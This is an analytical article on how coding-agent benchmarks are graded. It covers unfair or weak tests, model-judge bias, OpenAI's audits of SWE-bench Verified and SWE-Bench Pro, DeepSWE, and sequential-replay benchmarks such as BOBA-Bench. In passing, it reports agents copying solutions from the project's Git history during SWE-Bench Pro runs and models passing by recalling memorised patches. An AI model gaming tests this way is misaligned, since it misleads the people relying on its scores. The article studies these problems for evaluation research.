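Automatic checks can also catch some unneeded edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a procedure that undoes parts of a passing patch as long as the agent's own tests still pass. It cannot help with the 56% of patches that changed only one unit of code. The agents' tests were also unreliable, since 450 of the 2,945 patches checked this way did not consistently pass tests written by the same agent. If the tests are weak, the procedure may remove an edit that the fix needs.

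FrontierCode runs an agent's tests on the old code and requires them to fail. Human reviewers do not reliably enforce this rule. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' performance fixes, found that in most merged fixes the new tests also passed on the unfixed code. It also found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged. A maintainer's approval is therefore evidence about whether a project will accept a patch, but it does not prove that the patch works.

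### Review by a language model

A language model that reads every patch can judge quality as well as behaviour, but its verdicts are not very dependable.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared model judges with test results on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from 35 submissions that all used the mini-SWE-agent harness. Three judge models ranked the submissions in roughly the same order as the tests did, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.79. This agreement is good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but less useful for comparing successive versions of an agent.

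The difficulty is easiest to see in a formula. Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on a share p of tasks. If the judge accepts a share a of the passing patches and a share f of the failing ones, it accepts

$$q = ap + f(1-p)$$

of all patches. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a rise in p from 60% to 70% moves q from 66% to 72%. The judge therefore reports an improvement of 6 points instead of 10. This shrinks the difference between two versions but does not reverse it, as long as a and f are the same for both.

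Li found that the judges accepted failing patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. If f, the share of failing patches accepted, rises from 0.3 to 0.4 in the example while the true pass rate p stays at 60%, the judged pass rate q rises from 66% to 70%, and an agent that has not improved appears 4 points better. In 8 of 60 comparisons between versions, a judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the test results could not establish. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

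Stronger agents may write more convincing wrong patches. However, tests can reject valid solutions, so some of the failing patches that the judges accepted may have been correct, and such patches could be more common among strong agents' failures. Li treats the test results as a reference standard rather than the truth, and humans have not yet independently reviewed the patches.

The study also doesn't show whether a judge can find wrong patches that pass the tests, which is the most important use of a judge in a replay. Li scored the judges against the tests, so a judge that correctly rejected such a patch would have counted as mistaken. Measuring this ability would require a set of passing patches that people had already sorted into right and wrong.

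Until such a measurement exists, a model is more useful for writing tests than for giving verdicts. When PatchDiff produces a test that gives different results on an agent's patch and the developers' patch, anybody can run it and see the difference. A person still has to decide which behaviour is right, but can consider one specific input instead of a whole patch. Generating the tests for *UTBoost* cost an average of $1.60 per task, so even a small team could afford to do this for its own commits, and its programmers could spend their reading time on the patches that behave differently.

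## Tests that reject correct code, and tasks written from scratch instead

Every extra test can catch another wrong patch, but it can also reject a correct one. The developers' own tests reject some correct patches too.

### How a correct change can fail

An overly strict test requires an implementation detail that the task does not call for. OpenAI gives an example from Pylint, a code checker that supplies some of SWE-bench's tasks. A user wanted pyreverse, Pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers added a function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it, but the name appears nowhere in the issue. If a model puts equally good code in a function with another name, Python cannot load the test file and every test in it fails. SWE-bench's filter for missing names should have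 removed this task, and the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified should have caught it, but neither did.

Other tests check behaviour that the task statement doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which $x^n$ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it left out x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The developers' pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and its release note lists support for non-prime p. The tests cover all three issues, but the task statement describes only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

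A task statement can also mislead the model by contradicting the tests or pointing towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a misleading SWE-Bench Pro task, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The model must convert table-of-contents entries to Markdown. The statement's examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the withheld tests require two.

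A model might guess the name `get_annotation` or fix the other bugs in `nthroot_mod` without being asked. It can pass the OpenLibrary task only if it doesn't follow the examples it was given.

### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3, its model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person. Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests of unstated requirements and 7 had other problems.

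The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The real rate may be somewhat higher, since o3 can pass an overly strict test when it happens to write what the test requires. Choosing tasks this way also misses many weak tests, because a model is more likely to pass those every time.

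OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and published the results in July. An automated filter checked the task statements, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code examined each task. They could run the tests and read nearby code to see whether it clarified anything the task statement left unspecified. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five trained engineers judged each task from its statement, tests and reference patch before they could consult the automated analysis.

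| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Main fault is something else | about 170 | about 180 |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's figures for weak tests, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. The agents and engineers disagreed mostly about weak tests. Both found that between 23% and 25% of the tasks were too strict, left out a requirement or misled the model.

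Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in this way, so the audit could have missed some faults. It is also unclear how OpenAI combined the engineers' labels. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, but if that is true of all 286 flagged tasks, one would expect the engineers to have judged more than 249 of them broken.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken and has retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI had something to gain from doubts about it, since R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%. But anyone can download the public tasks and check a case like the two spaces.

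### How grading errors change scores

Suppose a model writes a correct change for a share p of the tasks. If the tests reject a share r of its correct changes and accept a share a of its wrong ones, its observed score is

$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

This has the same form as the formula for a model judge's verdicts. For two models A and B with the same r and a, subtracting one score from the other gives

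$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(1 - a - r)$$

Grading errors therefore shrink the measured gap between the models. With r = 20% and a = 10%, models that really solve 80% and 60% of the tasks score 66% and 52%, so a 20-point lead is measured as 14 points.

The share of tasks with unfair tests differs from r, because an unfair test may still accept many correct changes. Yu and colleagues, for example, had to correct their strengthened tests for 53 of 500 tasks, and reported this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this figure is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests would reject.

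Datacurve, which developed DeepSWE, tried to measure how often tests misjudge individual patches. It had a language model judge the same 900 SWE-Bench Pro runs in which it found agents copying from the Git history, and compared the model's verdicts with the test results. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the tests accepted wrong changes "8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones "24% of the time".

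The 8.5% and 24% must both be shares of all runs, although this wording suggests that a = 8.5% and r = 24%. VentureBeat also gives the overall share of incorrect verdicts as 32%, which is about the sum of the two figures. If 8.5% of wrong changes and 24% of correct ones had got the wrong verdict, the overall share would be between 8.5% and 24%.

Converting these figures into r and a requires q, the share of runs that passed. The share of runs with a correct change is q − 8.5% + 24%, or q plus 15.5 percentage points. r is 24% divided by that share, and a is 8.5% divided by the share of runs with an incorrect change. VentureBeat does not give q for the ten model configurations together, so the table shows three possible values.

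| Runs that passed (q) | Correct changes (p) | r | a | 1 − a − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55.5% | 43% | 19% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 65.5% | 37% | 25% | 0.39 |
| 60% | 75.5% | 32% | 35% | 0.34 |

By these figures, a real lead of 10 points would be measured as 3 or 4 points. Taking 8.5% and 24% at face value would give a factor of 0.68 and a measured lead of nearly 7 points, which understates how much the lead shrinks.

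Even the corrected calculation depends on the judge. According to a summary accompanying the talk by Shi, the Datacurve engineer, the audit measures disagreement between the tests and the judge rather than error. If half the runs passed, the judge approved 48% of the patches that failed the tests. An overly lenient judge would produce a figure like that, and in Li's study, model judges accepted failing patches more often when a stronger agent had written them.

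OpenAI's audit provides a rough check on Datacurve's 24%. Suppose that the tests rejected every correct change on the 180 tasks that the engineers faulted for something other than weak tests, and that models solved those tasks as often as the rest. With p at 65.5%, about 16% of all runs would be false rejects. The difference could mean that the judge was lenient or that OpenAI missed some faults. It could also be chance, because the 900 runs cover only 30 tasks. If the runs on a task mostly get the same verdict, the 95% margin of error on the 24% is around 15 points.

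The formula for the gap also assumes that grading errors affect all models equally. Suppose a = 20% for models A and B, but B has memorized enough of the projects to supply the names that the tests expect, so r is 40% for A and 20% for B. If A really solves 60% of the tasks and B solves 55%, A scores 44% and B scores 53%, so the errors reverse their ranking.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

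A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. R&D World, using Anthropic's system cards, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score equals 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones, or 70%.

Some of these passes could be luck, and OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with `get_annotation` without having seen it. But a 70% success rate is very high if each pass requires guessing a detail that the statement leaves out.

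Recall is a better explanation for some tasks, such as the Django one for which GPT-5.2 already knew the parameter `edit_only`. Anthropic disputes that contamination explains its models' gains. According to notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the company had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch was memorised. The model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. This is a reasonable way to find copied patches, but it would probably miss a patch that is original except for one remembered name, which can be enough to pass an overly strict test.

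The engineers may also have overstated the faults. They had the reference patch and the tests, so they could see that a valid solution might fail, but not how often a strong model would write such a solution. A test that rejects three unusual designs and accepts the obvious one is unfair, but most models will pass it. A careful model that tries `nthroot_mod` on a range of inputs might also find the two bugs that the statement leaves out.

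Scores on SWE-Bench Pro give some support to this. If none of the 170 to 180 tasks with faults other than weak tests were solvable, the highest possible score would be between 75% and 77%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. OpenAI found far less contamination in this benchmark, so recall is a less likely explanation, but an agent could have copied some solutions from the Git history if Anthropic had not removed it.

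All three explanations probably contribute, but the published scores do not show how much each one does. A better test would use commits from after the models' knowledge cutoffs that have the same kinds of fault. Models that pass by guessing well or working thoroughly should do about as well on those commits, while models that rely on recall should do much worse. Until someone runs that comparison, a lead of a few points near the top of SWE-bench Verified is poor evidence of better programming, because it may only mean that one model is better at reproducing choices the developers never wrote down.

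### Loosening the tests

An unfair test can sometimes be repaired. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses two judges to flag tasks in SWE-bench Verified on which a reasonable correct fix would fail. The researchers loosen the tests for those tasks and regrade patches that the top 30 submissions had already produced, which avoids the cost of running any agent again. They accept a loosened set of tests only if it meets three conditions:

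- At least one of the tests for the requested change still fails on the unfixed code.
- The reference patch passes every test.
- Every patch that passed the original tests still passes.

On the flagged tasks, 90% of the 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests for the requested change, compared with 51% of the 812 failing patches on tasks that neither judge flagged. One would expect this difference if the flagged tests were rejecting good work. It does not prove that the patches were correct, though, because a patch that does nothing would also fail only those tests.

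The three conditions have a similar gap. They guarantee that the loosened tests still reject the original bug, but a half-finished fix that the old tests rejected might now pass, so somebody has to read the newly accepted patches, or at least a sample of them.

A team that replays its own commits can start by reading the changes that its best model fails. Its programmers know which details matter to them, and they can rewrite a test that requires an exact string, as Databricks did, without guessing what the original developers intended. There are also few tasks to read, since a model that resolves 70% of 200 commits leaves 60 failures.

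### DeepSWE and tasks written for testing

OpenAI now favours having experienced developers write tasks specifically to test models. It argues that issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between people, so the description, code and tests often do not fit together as a self-contained task. According to The Decoder, OpenAI does not recommend a particular replacement for SWE-Bench Pro.

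DeepSWE, which Datacurve released in May 2026, is the best-known example of this approach. Its 113 tasks are in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go, and cover 91 projects, most of which have only one task. Datacurve recruits the task writers through a platform with competitions and bounties, and they are often maintainers of or regular contributors to the project they write for. Epoch AI notes that the solutions never become part of the projects, which limits what a model could have learned about the solutions in training.

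The statements are shorter than those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the changes are much larger. VentureBeat gives these averages:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task statement | 4,614 characters | 2,158 characters |
| Lines added by the reference solution | 120 | 668 |
| Files changed by the reference solution | 5 | 7 |

A short statement works only if the tests do not depend on details that it leaves out, so DeepSWE's tests check behaviour that a user of the code could observe. For `parse_duration`, such a test would call the function with "2h" and compare the result with 7200. It would not import a helper function that the author wrote, so a model could divide the work among functions in any way. The statement still has to name `parse_duration` and specify that the result must be in seconds.

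Failures are also easier to interpret when the tests check behaviour. Shi describes a common failure on tasks that require support for both synchronous calls, where the program waits for a result, and asynchronous calls, where it carries on in the meantime. Claude models often added support only for synchronous calls. A test for asynchronous calls shows this directly, whereas a failed import shows almost nothing about the code.

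Datacurve also ran its audit on 30 DeepSWE tasks. The judge found that the tests accepted a wrong change in 0.3% of runs and rejected a correct one in 1.1%. If half the runs passed, the factor 1 − a − r would be about 0.97, so the gap between two models' scores would be nearly as large as the true gap.

The contrast with SWE-Bench Pro is stronger evidence than either set of figures alone, because a judge that was lenient on both benchmarks would also have found many false rejects in DeepSWE. But Datacurve has a commercial interest in this result too, and its judge may agree more often with tests that people wrote together with the task statement. Engineers with no stake in either benchmark could resolve much of this doubt by reading a few hundred of the disputed runs, since VentureBeat reports that Datacurve has published the tasks and the records of every attempt.

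The models' scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE, compared with about 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. In the first DeepSWE results, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero. If half the runs passed, the error rates Datacurve found would shrink a 70-point range on DeepSWE to about 28 points on SWE-Bench Pro, close to the actual range.

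However, grading errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Haiku could really solve none of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, its entire 39% score would have to come from wrong patches that passed. More likely, Haiku can make many 120-line changes but hardly any 668-line ones.

The benchmarks' instructions also differ. SWE-Bench Pro's standard prompt tells agents not to modify the tests, and many seem to take this to mean they shouldn't write new ones either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran its own tests in 28% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 18%. On DeepSWE, whose instructions don't mention this, both did so in over 80% of runs. An agent that tests its own work can find its mistakes before it stops, so the prompt may lower SWE-Bench Pro scores for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

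### An outside check of DeepSWE

Writing a task by hand does not guarantee that it works. For *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) applied each task's reference solution to the project and ran the tests five days after the release. All 113 solutions failed in the first run. Kim suspected his own setup, because 113 separate errors were implausible, and found that his machine lacked a piece of software the tests needed.

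After Kim fixed this, 109 solutions passed and 4 failed. The four failed again when he ran each on its own. The task could be broken, a test could be flaky, or something in the environment could have changed since Datacurve built it. Kim does not claim to know which. He argues only that nobody should trust these tasks until Datacurve finds the cause.

The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. SWE-bench runs the same check on every task before accepting it. This gives a replay an advantage, but a purpose-written benchmark can easily add the check. Four faulty tasks are 3.5% of the total, which does not contradict Datacurve's much lower error rate. A random sample of 30 tasks has about a 29% chance of containing none of the four, and a faulty task adds to the false rejects only when a model solves it correctly.

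Kim also looked for one of the 113 features in its project's existing code, pull requests and issues, and found no trace of it. This fits Datacurve's claim that the tasks are original, but Kim checked only one. DeepSWE's protection against contamination will also weaken with time, because the published files include the reference solutions. Datacurve hides them from the agent during a test, but anyone collecting training data can download them.

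Purpose-written tests have also rejected valid solutions in Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the firm adopted a new version in November 2026 that kept all 66 tasks but corrected those tests. People who write tests for a benchmark can make the same mistakes as developers who write them for a patch, but they have more reason to look for them, because their tests are meant to grade other people's solutions.

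### What purpose-written tasks lose

A past commit is evidence that somebody needed a change enough to make it, whereas somebody writing a benchmark task only has to think it would make a good test. Maintainers who know a project well can propose realistic tasks, but they also choose ones that are difficult, self-contained and possible to check. The resulting selection differs from the one in SWE-bench but isn't necessarily more representative.

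Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too few tasks on finding bugs and reorganising code, which take up much of an engineer's time. It also has none in C++ or Java, the most common languages among the Google bug fixes that Rondon and colleagues studied. SWE-bench Verified has the opposite imbalance, since it consists mostly of small bug fixes. A team that mainly makes short repairs to a Java system would learn little from a DeepSWE score about how well a model would do that work.

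Purpose-written tasks also take a long time to produce. Lu and colleagues report 40 hours per task, so FrontierCode's 150 tasks took about 6,000 hours, more than three years of one person's working time. At the same rate, the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro would take about 29,000 hours. The automated collection in *SWE-rebench V2* produced more than 32,000 tasks, though with far less checking of each one.

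The benchmark has only 113 tasks, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points at 95% confidence. Epoch AI notes that each configuration attempts the whole set four times, which reduces the effect of luck but adds no new tasks. GPT-5.4's two-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is therefore no reason to prefer it.

A benchmark of this size may not stay useful for long either. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October 2026, four months after adding it to its index. A company can replay new commits every few months with little work, but a set of hand-written tasks takes thousands of hours to replace.

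FrontierCode suggests a compromise. At least some of its tasks must come from changes that a project really made, because Artificial Analysis gives an attempt zero if the agent looked up the original pull request or its merge commit. Maintainers then write the checks with other people's solutions in mind. According to Lu and colleagues, FrontierCode accepts wrong changes 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, though this is a company's claim about its own benchmark. Tasks made this way are still based on work that somebody needed, but each still takes 40 hours to make.

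A team with its own repository can do this in less time. Its programmers already know the code, and they can keep the old commit, rewrite the statement and replace only the tests that depend on the original solution. If this took two hours per commit, 100 commits would take 200 hours. That is a lot for a team of five, but writing 100 new tasks at FrontierCode's rate would take 4,000 hours.

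## Replaying commits in sequence rather than one at a time

A commit replay and a hand-written DeepSWE task both start from code that people wrote and tested. If the model makes a mistake, it fails that task, but the next task starts from human code again. When a developer gives an agent one request after another, each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, including any mistakes.

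Suppose an agent changes `parse_duration` to accept days, and the new version handles "2d" but gives the wrong result for "1d2h". Nobody notices the bug, and the next task is to write a function that adds up a list of durations, with tests that include "1d2h". The agent could write the new function correctly and still fail, because that function calls the faulty one. In a single-commit replay, the second task would start from the developers' working version.

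In sequential replay, evaluators take a run of consecutive changes from a project's history and issue each request on the code the agent left after the previous one, without resetting it. This tests whether success on single commits predicts success in continuous work.

### How BOBA-Bench turns a history into chains

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduced BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each from 140 Python repositories. A program goes through each project's commits and groups them until the group changes both tests and other code. If the group has at least one fail-to-pass test, the program keeps it as a request. Otherwise, it adds the next commits. The median request combines three commits and changes 73 lines. Most of the projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain.

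A language model, usually one of three versions of Claude Opus, wrote each task statement from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked issues, without seeing the developers' solution. It was instructed to describe only behaviour that the tests check and to name every function they call. Two models then attempted the tasks, starting from the developers' code, and at least one of them solved 78% of the tasks in the final benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta had models look for missing information in the remaining statements, then rewrote some and kept others they judged hard but fair.

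Three models from different companies also compared each statement with the hidden tests, and all three had to accept the same wording. No person has reviewed the statements yet. As a last check, the developers' own changes had to pass every test at all 20 steps.

During a run, the agent receives each request in a new conversation, so only the code carries over. The agent does not learn whether its last change passed, or that the requests form a sequence. After each request, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, except where the developers later changed the behaviour. The hidden tests never enter the agent's copy of the project. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times.

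### Completion rates for requests and chains

A chain counts as completed if the final code passes every test that still applies. The models completed 51% of chains on average, compared with about 95% of individual requests when each started from the developers' code. The last column counts only chains in which every request passed at its own step and no working test ever broke.

| Model | Single requests | Chains completed | Chains with no failure on the way |
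|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.7% | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

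Chains separate the models far better than single requests do, with chain scores spanning 27.5 points and single-request scores only 3.3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.2, but this is weak evidence that single requests fail to predict continuous work, because the single-request scores are very close together and each comes from a different set of requests. The single-request scores also leave out many difficult projects, because Cuadron and Gupta measured them only at points that the model had already reached with working code of its own. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 repositories had no such point.

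Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5 is probably real. On their first attempts, Opus 5.5 completed 38 chains that Opus 5 did not, and the reverse happened for 21. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The seven models scoring from 44.2% to 53.2% are mostly too close to rank.

When four models repeated 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, none completed more chains than it had in the original harness.

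BOBA-Bench is still exposed to contamination because nearly all its requests predate the models' knowledge cutoffs. Three Claude models could often continue a fragment of the developers' changes almost word for word. They did not clearly complete more chains from repositories they had memorised than from others, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a sizeable advantage.

### How small failure rates compound

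The fall from 95% to 51% exaggerates the effect of building on earlier mistakes, because it compares success on one request with success on twenty. If a model fails each request with probability h, and the failures are independent, its chance of completing n requests without a failure is

$$(1-h)^n$$

A model that fails 3% of single requests should get through about 54% of 20-request chains without a failure ($0.97^{20}$). At a 5% failure rate, that falls to about 36%, even if the model's mistakes never make later requests harder.

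On average, about 40% of chains had no failure, close to that prediction. Cuadron and Gupta also measured how often each model failed on a request when the chain had gone well so far. For Opus 5.5 the rate was about 2.8% per request, which predicts that 57% of chains will have no failure, and 56% of its first attempts had none. For Opus 4.8 it was about 6%, which predicts 29%, and the observed figure was 27.5%. Some agreement is inevitable because the failure rates come from the same runs, but the formula would fit badly if the models failed much more often late in a chain than early.

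Completion is higher when judged on the final code because a chain can recover from earlier failures. An agent sometimes fixes an old mistake while working on the same code for another reason. A failed test can also drop out of the final check because the developers later replaced the behaviour it covered. Among first attempts, 360 of the 1,697 chains that had a failure passed everything at the end. However, only 27% of failed tests ever passed again.

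These averages combine very easy and very hard chains. All ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains on their first attempt, and none completed any of another 44. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group. A team whose requests resemble the easy chains could let an agent work unsupervised for longer than the average suggests.

### Separating the agent's code from its mistakes

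Agents might do badly on later requests because their own code is harder to build on, or because it contains undetected mistakes. To test the first explanation, Cuadron and Gupta gave models the same request on two versions of a project, one with the developers' code and one with the agent's own code. The agent had retried as needed to pass every earlier request, up to a limit. Across eleven models, success averaged 1 point lower on the agent's code than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

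To test the second explanation, they looked at cases where an agent had submitted a request as finished but failed the hidden tests, and issued the next request as if nothing were wrong. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests. Five models failed 22% to 30% of the time, about 18 percentage points more often than after a verified success.

That difference is partly misleading, because a hard request is often followed by another hard one. Three of the models therefore also attempted the same requests from the developers' code:

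| Failure rate on the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Agent's code after an unnoticed failure | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

This comparison is the best evidence that unnoticed mistakes make later work harder. Request difficulty explains about half of the original gap for Fable 5, and for Fable 5 alone the remaining effect could be due to chance.

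Agents also broke features that already worked. Such regressions made up 44% of the first failures in a chain, and most damaged something the same agent had added earlier. In the project cleo, one request added three decorators, short markers that register a function as a command. The next request asked for a way to combine them on one function. GPT-5.6 Sol, starting a new conversation, saw in the history that the decorators were new and concluded that it had no existing behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two no longer worked when used alone, although all 41 tests it could see for that part of the program passed.

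Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions whose last run had passed were only slightly less likely to fail the hidden tests for the request. Their failure rate was 8.3%, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

### Reviews and failure reports

Ten models reviewed finished changes to catch mistakes that the first agent had missed. They were right only 53% of the time, even though they could run the code and write tests. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the 2,180 changes each model reviewed were wrong. Every wrong change came with a correct one that the same author model had written for the same request. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The three GPT models caught more of them, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

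Overly strict tests can't explain this result. When a model judge re-examined failures that looked like the tests' fault, it attributed 17% of all failures in the chains to the tests. If 17% of the changes the tests rejected were correct, a perfect reviewer would still agree with the tests about 92% of the time. However, the sample was difficult because the changes had usually been tested before they were submitted. Reviewers would probably catch more mistakes in code that nobody had run.

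Failure reports helped more than reviews. In another set of runs, when any request except the last in a chain failed verification, the agent received it again with a message reporting the failure and had one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains ranging from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3. Part of GLM-5.3's gain is luck, because the comparison used its first attempt at each chain, on which it completed 46.4%, below its eight-attempt average of 51.2%.

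The repairs also broke working tests, raising the share of chains with such a break by 3 to 9 percentage points. More specific reports worked better, at least for the two models with complete results. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures when the report named the failing tests, and 16.8% when it did not. A continuous integration server provides those names automatically, but only for tests that the project already has.

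### SWE-Milestone, SWE-STEPS and SWE-CI

Three earlier benchmarks also build each task on the agent's previous work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first called EvoClaw, groups commits by purpose. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-STEPS, which replays pull requests. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a distant commit to work towards.

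| Benchmark | Unit of work | Carried forward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | Commits that serve one development goal | Code and working environment | Best score of 38%, compared with over 80% on separate tasks |
| SWE-STEPS | Pull requests, 3 to 11 in a row | Code and conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44% in sequence and 66% separately |
| SWE-CI | The gap between two commits, on average 71 commits apart | Code | Most models broke a working test in over three-quarters of tasks |

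Deng, Chen and colleagues argue that single commits are too uneven to serve as tasks and whole releases are too large. They used a language model to sort the commits of seven projects into 98 milestones and work out which depend on which. An agent can start a milestone once it has finished the ones it depends on. Unlike BOBA-Bench, the score gives partial credit. It combines recall R, the share of the required fail-to-pass tests that now pass, with a precision P that falls as the agent breaks other tests:

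$$P = \frac{\text{fixed}+1}{\text{fixed}+\text{broken}+1} \qquad \text{Score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests and breaks 15 others has a recall of 80%, a precision of 37.5% and a score of 51%. No model fully resolved more than 13.4% of the milestones. The agents continued to implement new features but increasingly failed to keep old ones working, which fits the regressions in BOBA-Bench. The scores may exaggerate the decline, though, because a test that an agent breaks early appears to count against later milestones until it passes again.

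In SWE-STEPS, the agent sees test results and has up to three rounds to complete each pull request. The main comparison covers 80 pull requests in 15 chains. All five models did worse when they worked through the pull requests in sequence than when they attempted each one separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 53 completed to 35, while GPT-5.2 Chat fell from 45 to 39 and moved into first place. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.7, which suggests that results on separate tasks partly predict results in sequence, but five models are too few to establish this.

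The carried-over conversation caused some of the decline. A model judge classified 20 of Sonnet's 45 failures when replaying commits in sequence as attempts to solve an earlier request again. In one pandas task, the agent was supposed to fix a function that flattens nested data, but after seeing test output from an earlier pull request, it reimplemented the feature from that pull request instead. BOBA-Bench avoids this confusion by starting a new conversation for each request, so its results show the effect of faulty code more clearly.

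SWE-CI does not follow the developers' steps. One agent reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and another implements them without running the tests. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. If the project passes $n_0$ tests at the start and $n_*$ at the target commit, progress after round i is

$$a_i = \frac{n_i - n_0}{n_* - n_0}$$

as long as $n_i$, the number it passes then, is at least $n_0$. The final score is a weighted average of progress over the rounds, with weights $\gamma^i$. Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, on the reasoning that poorly structured code makes later changes harder. But the score also rises when a model reaches the target quickly, so it does not measure the quality of the structure alone. The regression results are easier to interpret. Only two of the 20 models, both versions of Claude Opus, completed more than half of the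 tasks without breaking a working test.

### Objections to sequential replay

The developers chose the order of requests while looking at their own code. After ten requests, the agent's code may be structured differently, and someone working with it might ask for something else next. If the developers turned `parse_duration` into a class and the agent kept one function, a request to add a method to the class makes little sense. Cuadron and Gupta reduce this problem by naming the required functions and classes in each statement, which also pushes the agent towards the developers' design. SWE-CI adapts its requirements to the current code, but its tests still come from the human version.

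Hidden tests can also depend on how the developers structured their code in ways the statements do not mention. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains after a model failed a hidden test when it started from its own code but passed when it started from the developers' code. They found these chains only through the models' results, so similar faults may remain. If 17% of failures are the tests' fault, as the model judge's verdicts suggest, an apparent failure rate of 5% per request is really about 4.2%. The expected share of chains without a failure would then rise from 36% to about 43%.

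Removing those chains may also have biased the comparison between agent-written and human-written code, because in those chains the agent's code was a worse starting point. If some of them contained real weaknesses that the earlier tests had missed, the average difference of 1 point is an underestimate.

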